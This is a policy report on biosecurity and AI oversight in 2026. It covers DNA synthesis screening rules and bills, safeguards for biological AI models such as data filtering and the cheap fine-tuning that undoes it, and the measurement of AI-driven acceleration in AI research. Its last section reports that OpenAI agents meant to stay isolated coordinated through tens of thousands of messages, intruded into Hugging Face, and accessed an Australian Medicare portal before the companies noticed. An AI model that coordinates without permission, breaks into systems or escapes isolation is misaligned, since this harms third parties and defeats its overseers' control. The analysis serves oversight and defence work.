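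If each review takes half an hour of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, the suppliers together spend about $500,000 a year, or 50 cents for each of the million orders. That is roughly $55,000 for each dangerous order flagged, which is very little compared with the cost of an epidemic. But if a stricter rule made the software flag 5% of harmless orders, reviews would cost $2.5 million a year and delay 50,000 legitimate orders.

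The actual costs may be higher or lower, but they are a burden for suppliers. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told American public radio that a near-match takes up a highly paid employee's time (KPBS (2019)). She also pointed out that genes were getting cheaper while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. Screening then makes up a growing share of the price, which gives suppliers more reason to skip it.

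False alarms can also make reviewers less careful. A reviewer who has approved a thousand flagged orders in a row may approve the next one out of habit. Secret test orders can show whether this is happening, because the tester knows which ones the supplier should have stopped.

### The policy of November 2026

The United States first made screening a condition of research funding in 2024. Under a framework from the White House science office, scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that publicly attested to following the framework. The requirement took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity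 Vulnerabilities* criticized the uncertainty about the old framework's status in the meantime.

That uncertainty became awkward in October 2026, when a stricter definition of a sequence of concern was due to take effect. Rutgers had told its scientists that from 13 October the framework would include sequences known to make an organism harmful, even if they did not come from a regulated pathogen or toxin. This matters for AI because a newly designed sequence might be dangerous without closely resembling anything on a list. But judging what a sequence does is much harder than judging what it looks like. Eleven days before the change, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted that the government had still not issued the promised guidance.

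The White House released the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November. The fullest public analysis is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

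To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a screener that the measurement agency NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report in *Science*. They take full effect in October 2027, so most of the system is not yet operating as of early December 2026.

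| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | The same |
| Length screened | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Choice of software | Supplier's own choice | Only screeners that NIST has verified |
| Proof of compliance | Supplier's own public statement | Certification, with NIST testing screeners and suppliers |
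| Benchtop machines | Controls on their sale | Machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Reports | From suppliers | From suppliers, and from screeners directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

The biggest change under NSTM-6 is that NIST will test screeners and suppliers with realistic mock attacks. Wayne State University's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis* lists six duties under the earlier 2024 framework, the first of which was to write a statement promising to meet the others. NTI calls the result a patchwork of self-attestation. NIST will also write the standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

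NIST will have to keep testing, because a screener that passes today may fail against a new technique. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found that screening software could miss some protein sequences that AI had redesigned, and screening companies released fixes before the study came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

NIST is better prepared to test screening software than customer checks. A tester can run a standard set of sequences through any screener and count the mistakes, but there is no equivalent set of customers. For this reason, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium advised the government to begin outside assessment with sequence screening, using test data from NIST, and to develop measurable standards for the other steps at the same time (EBRC (2025)). A supplier could therefore be certified with excellent software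 but mediocre customer checks.

The penalties fall mainly on research institutions. NSTM-6 ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. NTI reports that a violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties would not deter a terrorist, but they are meant to make universities stop their staff from buying DNA from suppliers that do not screen, which would deprive those suppliers of many customers.

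Direct reports to the FBI should help investigators connect suspicious orders placed with different companies. But in the example above, if companies automatically reported every flagged order, the authorities would receive 10,000 innocent cases and nine dangerous ones. The reports will be much more useful if they include the result of the human review. NIST has the job of standardising how and when companies report.

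### Buyers without federal money

Private individuals and start-ups funded by venture capital can still buy DNA from suppliers that don't screen orders. The White House wrote that agencies should implement NSTM-6 in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but it included no means of enforcement. In June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) had asked the White House science office what further authority it needed from Congress. A rule that binds every supplier would require a statute, because the executive order works through conditions on federal grants.

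Some of the gap may close without a law. A supplier that serves both universities and private firms may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes companies will do this. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that supplier would be the obvious choice for a buyer who wants to avoid it.

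Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would move responsibility for screening from the buyer to the seller. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar wrote the Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen orders and undergo audits and simulated attacks, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI. The House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

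Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and aims for a law early in the next Congress. Its preferred version would cover suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, whether their customers are American or foreign. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, compared with at least every four years under NSTM-6. NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

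A statute would also last longer than NSTM-6, which a president can rewrite as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 framework. A supplier that expects the rules to change again may put off spending money to comply with them.

The bills have unusually broad support. An open letter of June 2026 called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. According to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make DNA. The DNA makers' signatures are more significant than the AI executives', because DNA makers would have to do the work. But they also have a commercial motive, since a company that already screens gains from a law that forces its cheaper rivals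 to do the same.

### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

A national rule cannot stop someone from ordering from another country, so other governments' rules matter too. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and buyers to choose suppliers that do, but following it is voluntary. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, including those from privately funded buyers. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree on the text before it can become law.

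Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also lists New Zealand among the places with an initiative parallel to the American one. New Zealand is the clearest example of why small countries need the cooperation of larger ones, because it can set conditions for its own laboratories and for imports, but its market is too small for foreign suppliers to redesign their procedures around it.

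Under NSTM-6, a foreign company that wants to sell to American universities has to meet the American standard. Hopkins argues that the United States is a large enough market for this to spread screening around the world without a treaty, though it is only a possibility. The incentive is strong for suppliers that already export to the United States, but it doesn't affect those that sell only at home or to customers who don't care about certification.

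### Objections to screening

Screening costs money and delays some orders, so suppliers that screen can lose customers to careless competitors that ship the same day. The European Commission recognised this disadvantage in the analysis behind its Biotech Act. Free tools remove part of the cost. SecureDNA screens orders anywhere in the world without charge, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, gives away its own screening software. A small supplier still has to connect the software to its ordering system, pay someone to review flagged orders, and keep records that an auditor can use. A better solution is to require all suppliers to screen, so that none loses customers by doing so. The cost per order is probably small.

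Universities also complain about the extra work, and Esvelt expects the new policy to create an enormous amount of it for staff who oversee biosafety at research institutions. An official list of certified suppliers should make ordinary purchases easy to check, but someone will still have to deal with old contracts, borrowed machines and researchers who buy DNA on their own.

**Foreign suppliers.** Gronvall objects that NSTM-6 applies only in the United States. A determined buyer could look for a foreign company that does not screen. Domestic screening is still useful, because the buyer has to find such a company and may not know in advance which ones would refuse the order and report it. Monrad and colleagues want to preserve that uncertainty. Their goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise sequences of concern in realistic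 tests. Even if they succeed, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen, so it would matter a good deal to keep secret which ones.

The screening system depends on NIST, which may not have the money to run it. NIST has to write standards, verify screeners, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers, but the White House made these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy warns that NIST must do a great deal in a short time without knowing whether it will get the money. If NIST falls behind, agencies could either delay the rules or accept suppliers that nobody has properly tested. Accepting those suppliers would bring back the self-certification that NSTM-6 was supposed to end.

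Private bodies could do some of the testing under NIST's supervision. EBRC reported that IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA were already preparing to assess sequence screening in 2025. SecureDNA and IBBIS also supply screening tools, so the government would have to make sure that no organisation tested its own software. Congress could also pay for the work. The bills would give NIST a firmer mandate, but without an appropriation it would be in much the same position as before.

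**Older machines.** Gronvall also points out that the controls on benchtop synthesisers apply only to new ones. Laboratories already own many machines that will print whatever their users ask for. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but does not require it. The problem will shrink as these machines wear out, and would shrink faster if owners were paid to replace them. Monrad and colleagues say that as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing these devices.

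The length rule is another weak point. Esvelt welcomes the policy but thinks a fixed minimum length leaves room for evasion. Monrad and colleagues, who are working on ways to screen shorter pieces, agree that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because laboratories have become better at assembling DNA. Shorter pieces match more organisms by chance, so screening them will probably produce more false alarms and more work for reviewers unless the software also improves.

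Dangerous material can also come from sources other than synthetic DNA. Scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence, and pathogens exist in nature and in laboratory collections. Sentinel Bio has therefore begun a second programme on live pathogens, the plasmids that laboratories trade, and companies that do experiments for hire. Gronvall, who supports screening, calls it one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help against any epidemic, deliberate or not.

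## Biological AI models, trusted access and public defence

A DNA supplier sees a dangerous design only when somebody orders it. Biological AI models, which learn from genomes or proteins instead of text, are the AI tools best suited to producing such a design.

### Too small for the rules

The laws on frontier models cover only general-purpose models, but even without that limit, their compute thresholds would be far too high to cover almost any biological model. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, released Evo 2, which it built with the chipmaker NVIDIA and researchers from three universities. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* calls it the largest AI model for biology to date. Its larger version has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides of DNA. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight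 per nucleotide, training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about one forty-fifth of the American states' 10²⁶.

Most biological models are much smaller. The first Evo had 7 billion weights and learned from 300 billion nucleotides, according to NVIDIA, so its training needed roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/800 of the EU threshold. President Biden's revoked order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it more than twentyfold, but the first Evo would have been well below it. A threshold low enough to cover the first Evo would also burden academic groups whose models have nothing to do with pathogens.

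These models are small and cheap to train. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained a protein model with 3 billion weights. Training it would cost about $19,000 at the chip prices and efficiency they assume. Universities and research institutes can afford that, and they often give the weights away. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, people have downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times and the training data more than 48,000 times.

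A biological model also cannot recognise its user's intent or refuse a request, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. Any protection has to come from controls on its training data, weights or users.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The usual safeguard is to leave dangerous viruses out of the training data. Arc excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells) from the data for both Evo models. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made Evo 2 worse at making predictions about human viruses.

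Maiwald and colleagues, a team that includes staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of such filtering. They trained the protein model ESM-2 at five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins, out of a maximum of 1, rose by 0.196. The filtered model's score rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered model's score rose 99% as much as the unfiltered model's.

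Filtering therefore has almost no effect on most biologists' work, but it hinders virologists, including those who work on vaccines. The protection is also patchy, because most of the loss was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about the influenza family hardly got worse.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models, which means training them further, on the missing proteins. Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost at most about $80 in chip time. Anyone doing this would need the missing data and some skill in training models, but the proteins in this experiment came from a public database. Filtering is still harder to reverse than other safeguards for open-weight models, such as training a chatbot to refuse. Maiwald and colleagues tested predictions about proteins, not the design of working viruses, so the results don't show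 how much filtering, or undoing it, changes the risk of an attack.

### Controlling the data

Filtering would stay effective longer if the excluded data were hard to get. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five levels. The vast majority would be at level 0 and unrestricted. Level 1 covers the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Users would need permission to access level 1 data, and the provider would log their downloads. Level 4 covers data on variants of potentially pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains.

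At the two highest levels, scientists would need prior approval and would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which they send their code. The data stay inside, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, but training a large AI model in such a system would require far more computing power, which Congress would fund under the proposal.

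The restrictions would apply only to new data, so viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what mutations do to help design a more dangerous virus. Such measurements are expensive to produce, so controlling them is more practical than controlling code or chips. They concede that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences alone, and cite the AI-designed bacteriophages as work that relied on sequences.

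Delay is the main burden on legitimate science. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, presents managed access to human genome data as a useful precedent that has not prevented legitimate research. Bloomfield and colleagues are more critical of this precedent because committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide on a request, some scientists have found the decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Their proposal would give researchers a guaranteed deadline and an independent appeal. It would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when a delay of months could lead to deaths.

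One proposal is for Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would bind every scientist. If Congress is slow, the NIH could start by making the rules a condition of its grants. Like the federal policy on DNA screening, this would not cover privately funded laboratories.

### Review before publication

Funders could also require universities to have biological models tested before publishing the weights. *The time window before biological AI spreads* calls for evaluation while the weights are embargoed and argues that evaluators need to account for what a model might do with more biological data. Since fine-tuning can be cheap, evaluators could also test a copy fine-tuned on such data.

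Few university laboratories have anyone qualified to judge the results, and a public institute could not examine every new protein model. A workable rule would probably cover only models that were trained on restricted data or perform unusually well on human viruses. It would have to cover code and detailed methods as well as weights, because AI coding agents can already rebuild some of the simpler models from limited public information.

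### Who counts as a trusted scientist

Trusted access lets verified scientists use capabilities that a developer withholds from everyone else, and it works only for hosted models. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the company did not make protein design and other research biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model.

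*BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse the right biological questions, suggests dividing biological content into three categories. Developers would remove the most dangerous content from training data and refuse it to almost everyone, open the second category to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, and leave the rest open to everyone. It proposes the middle category because refusing harmless questions hinders scientists who rely on AI.

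For now, companies mostly decide for themselves whom to trust. Other fields verify people through their employers, but according to *BioTIER* nobody has systematically done so for AI and biosecurity. Checking that someone works at a university is easier than judging what they intend to do. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped write the 2010 guidance for DNA suppliers, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the officials involved did much less about customers' intent than about dangerous sequences.

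Relying on employers to vouch for users also gives weak protection against insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before any trial. He would presumably have passed any check based on employment.

*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that design software keep a signed record of how a user produced a sequence, in a form that reveals later tampering. A DNA supplier could then ask for the record along with the order. The technology exists, but nobody runs the shared system this would require, and few institutions have the staff to review the records. Records that nobody reads until after an attack can only help investigators.

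The burden would also be uneven. A large university can vouch for its professors and handle their paperwork. A start-up founder, an independent researcher or a virologist at an institution the company doesn't know may have no such help, even if the virologist works where the next outbreak is likely to begin. Companies could also turn people away for commercial reasons. Governments could reduce both problems by setting public criteria and providing a way to appeal outside the company, without running the verification themselves.

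### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use frontier AI to defend against disease. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes biological AI models, will contribute research and tools.

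The lab will be an independent non-profit that works closely with the government's health, animal health and defence laboratories. At the launch, the government had not named the lab's scientific advisory committee, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of its remit were missing. The same package included another £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

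One objection is that the companies paying for part of the defence are helping to create the danger. But it is partly fair that they pay, and their models may be the best tools for the job. The conflict of interest is also milder than when a developer pays its own evaluator, because the AI Security Institute, not the lab, is responsible for judging whether those models are safe.

The form of the contribution is more of a problem. Credits can be spent only on the donor's products and presumably cost the donor less than their face value. A lab that builds its methods around Claude or ChatGPT may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out, and its scientists may hesitate to criticise the companies in the meantime. The lab will also work with Britain's medicines regulator to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines, in which its AI partners have a commercial interest. Links between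 the AI companies and the government are already close. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, is a former AI adviser to the prime minister (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).

A compulsory levy would still make developers pay, but would let the lab choose which tools to buy. Without a levy, the government could publish the terms of the gifts and keep company representatives off the advisory committee.

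### RAND's layers

Controls on models, data and DNA can each fail, so in August RAND (2026) proposed combining nine measures that would each add an obstacle for an attacker. The work, led by Guerra, focuses on pandemics at least ten times the scale of COVID-19.

| Purpose | Measures | Most likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with little expertise |
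| Control materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Individuals and groups without their own supply |
| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | Groups whose activity leaves traces in several places |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | States and well-funded groups |

Sharing warning signs matters because each company sees only part of what an attacker does. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* gives the example of someone who tries several AI models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Each contact looks ambiguous on its own, but together they may form a clear warning. Somebody would have to run a common reporting system, and the companies would need legal permission to share customer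 information.

Suppose a small group downloads an open-weight chatbot and removes its safeguards, which RAND researchers found easy and cheap to do. Access limits on that model no longer help, and neither does monitoring of AI use, because no company sees the group's questions. Restrictions on unpublished pathogen data still work, and so does DNA screening if the group orders from a supplier that screens. Shared warnings can still reveal the group's purchases, but not its conversations with the model.

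If the group obtains its materials anyway, the authorities may catch it before an attack, but they are poorly equipped to do so. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it.

AI safeguards cannot stop an outbreak once a pathogen has been released. Health services have to detect it, and Harvard's Belfer Center warns that they often do so only once a disease is spreading. Testing wastewater and air for unfamiliar genetic material could help them detect it sooner. Vaccines and treatments then limit deaths if they can be developed and made fast enough.

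Attribution means working out who was responsible for an attack, partly by comparing the pathogen's genome with known strains and laboratory records. It can deter attackers only if they believe beforehand that they could be identified. Britain has set up a network of forensic laboratories for this purpose, according to the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026). Fear of being discovered may restrain a government that worries about retaliation, and Guerra thinks it might slow a state weapons programme that safeguards on AI models would not. It would do much less to restrain a group that wants credit for the attack or expects to die.

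## What governments can see of AI research done by AI

A government that wants to act on runaway self-improvement has to know how much AI research AI systems are doing and whether progress is speeding up. A few companies hold nearly all of that information.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Better software does research faster, but each improvement takes more work than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when the research done so far doubles.

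If r is 1.3, the research total has to grow about 1.7-fold for capability to double, so each doubling takes about 1.7 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 1.7 ÷ 2, or about 0.85, times as long. In general, this factor is 2^((1−r)/r).

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
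| Second doubling | 135 days | 100 days | 85 days |
| Third doubling | 181 days | 100 days | 73 days |
| Ten doublings in total | Almost 15 years | 1,000 days | About 540 days |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold gain. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or chips. Taken literally, the model with r = 1.3 produces infinitely many doublings in about 680 days, so something it leaves out would eventually have to slow the process.

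The 100 days are only a round number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, over a period when people did most of the research.

### Chips, experiments and human review

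The model leaves out chips, experiments and human review. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, and a large training run can take weeks however capable the AI that designed it. People also need time to check the results. If training and review take up 50 of the first 100 days and AI cannot shorten them, then with r = 1.3 the second doubling takes about 93 days instead of 85, and no later doubling can take less than 50 days.

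*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds energy and data to the list of possible limits, and notes that a feedback loop does not have to run away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before a better AI speeds up research and the rising difficulty of finding improvements. In that model, the loop can be nearly closed with many people still taking part, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. A company can therefore truthfully report that humans remain involved while the loop grows stronger.

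Cunningham and colleagues split the process into two loops. In one, past discoveries make new ones harder or easier to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities in each loop to get its strength, and progress accelerates by itself if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

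For example, suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.3 and the second has two links of 0.8 each. The total is 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.94, so progress gradually slows. If one of the links strengthens to 0.9, the total becomes 1.02 and progress accelerates. A change that small would be hard to detect even inside the company.

The links can also weaken if AI lacks the judgement to choose good research problems or the company runs short of chips for experiments. Income from selling AI could pay for more chips and ease that shortage.

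### What the companies report

Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, using a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, where "collaborates" means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It does none of the measured work without human involvement.

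To build the index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic's own model, Claude, then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the task was.

The 26% is a share of work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from tasks Claude and people do together.

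OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028.

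Also in September, a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others discussed tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Pachocki has access to internal results, so his involvement makes the extrapolations somewhat more credible. But extrapolations from trends are weak evidence about whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself.

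### METR's estimate

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR compared Anthropic's recent progress on well-defined tasks with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Its best estimate was that progress had become about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

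According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the current acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff who write code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

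The estimate also depends on the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The main series is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score and favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

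METR does not accept payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Even if the pace has doubled, it may not double again, because AI could give research one large boost and progress could then continue at the new speed. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. That is below the threshold, but they also found that the gain per point has been growing.

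The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September 2026, he saw no acceleration in the available data, and he thinks the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR's evidence from unreleased models weakens his point about acceleration, but not his argument that each advance takes more computation and money than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar argument from research spending, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*.

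METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

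The evidence supports a real acceleration at Anthropic, probably caused mostly by AI, but does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. To find out whether it can, outsiders would need the same measurements from several successive models, including the ones Anthropic has not released.

### A threshold that Anthropic set for itself

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for runaway self-improvement. Cotra summarises it as the point when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

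Anthropic's assessment of itself against this threshold shows the limits of self-reporting. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

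In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up research less than twofold. METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

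On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before, saying it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's direction and the second a single model. But an official who read only the system card would have missed the more important finding.

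### Why release is too late

Rules that take effect when a company releases a model don't cover the use of internal models to develop their successors. The Indian Express reported that METR's assessment covered three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's staff could use each model to help develop the next without putting any of them on sale.

Outsiders who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that the public models alone fit a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise constant rate of progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure on Anthropic's benchmark index was higher, at 1.9, because it included the newer internal models.

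Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months and releases each one six months later. When government testers receive a model just before its release, the company has built three successors. The testers may judge the model correctly and still know little about the newer models doing the company's research.

### Two intrusions and when governments heard of them

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. So for at least four days officials could have known about the attack, but not that an American developer's AI was responsible.

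The public learned much more on 26 August, when METR published its investigation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Unless OpenAI briefed officials privately, governments had to wait six weeks for evidence of how well its agents could coordinate without permission.

The delay was longer in Australia. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access.

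In both cases, the company running the agents did not immediately notice what the agents had done, so a requirement to report faster would have removed only part of the delay. The intrusions also affected other organisations, which had a chance to detect them, whereas a research loop that is speeding up inside a company has no victim who could report it.

### Standard measures

Governments could require every developer to measure automation the same way. Strange Attractor's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* summarises a proposal for 14 metrics in four groups. The metrics include experiments on how well people can oversee AI, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and how research spending is split between labour and equipment.

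Epoch AI has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the work involved in each occupation. If two companies used the list, a figure of 26% would mean much the same at both. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient inside the laboratories, how companies divide research spending among people, data and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They think companies could publish these figures.

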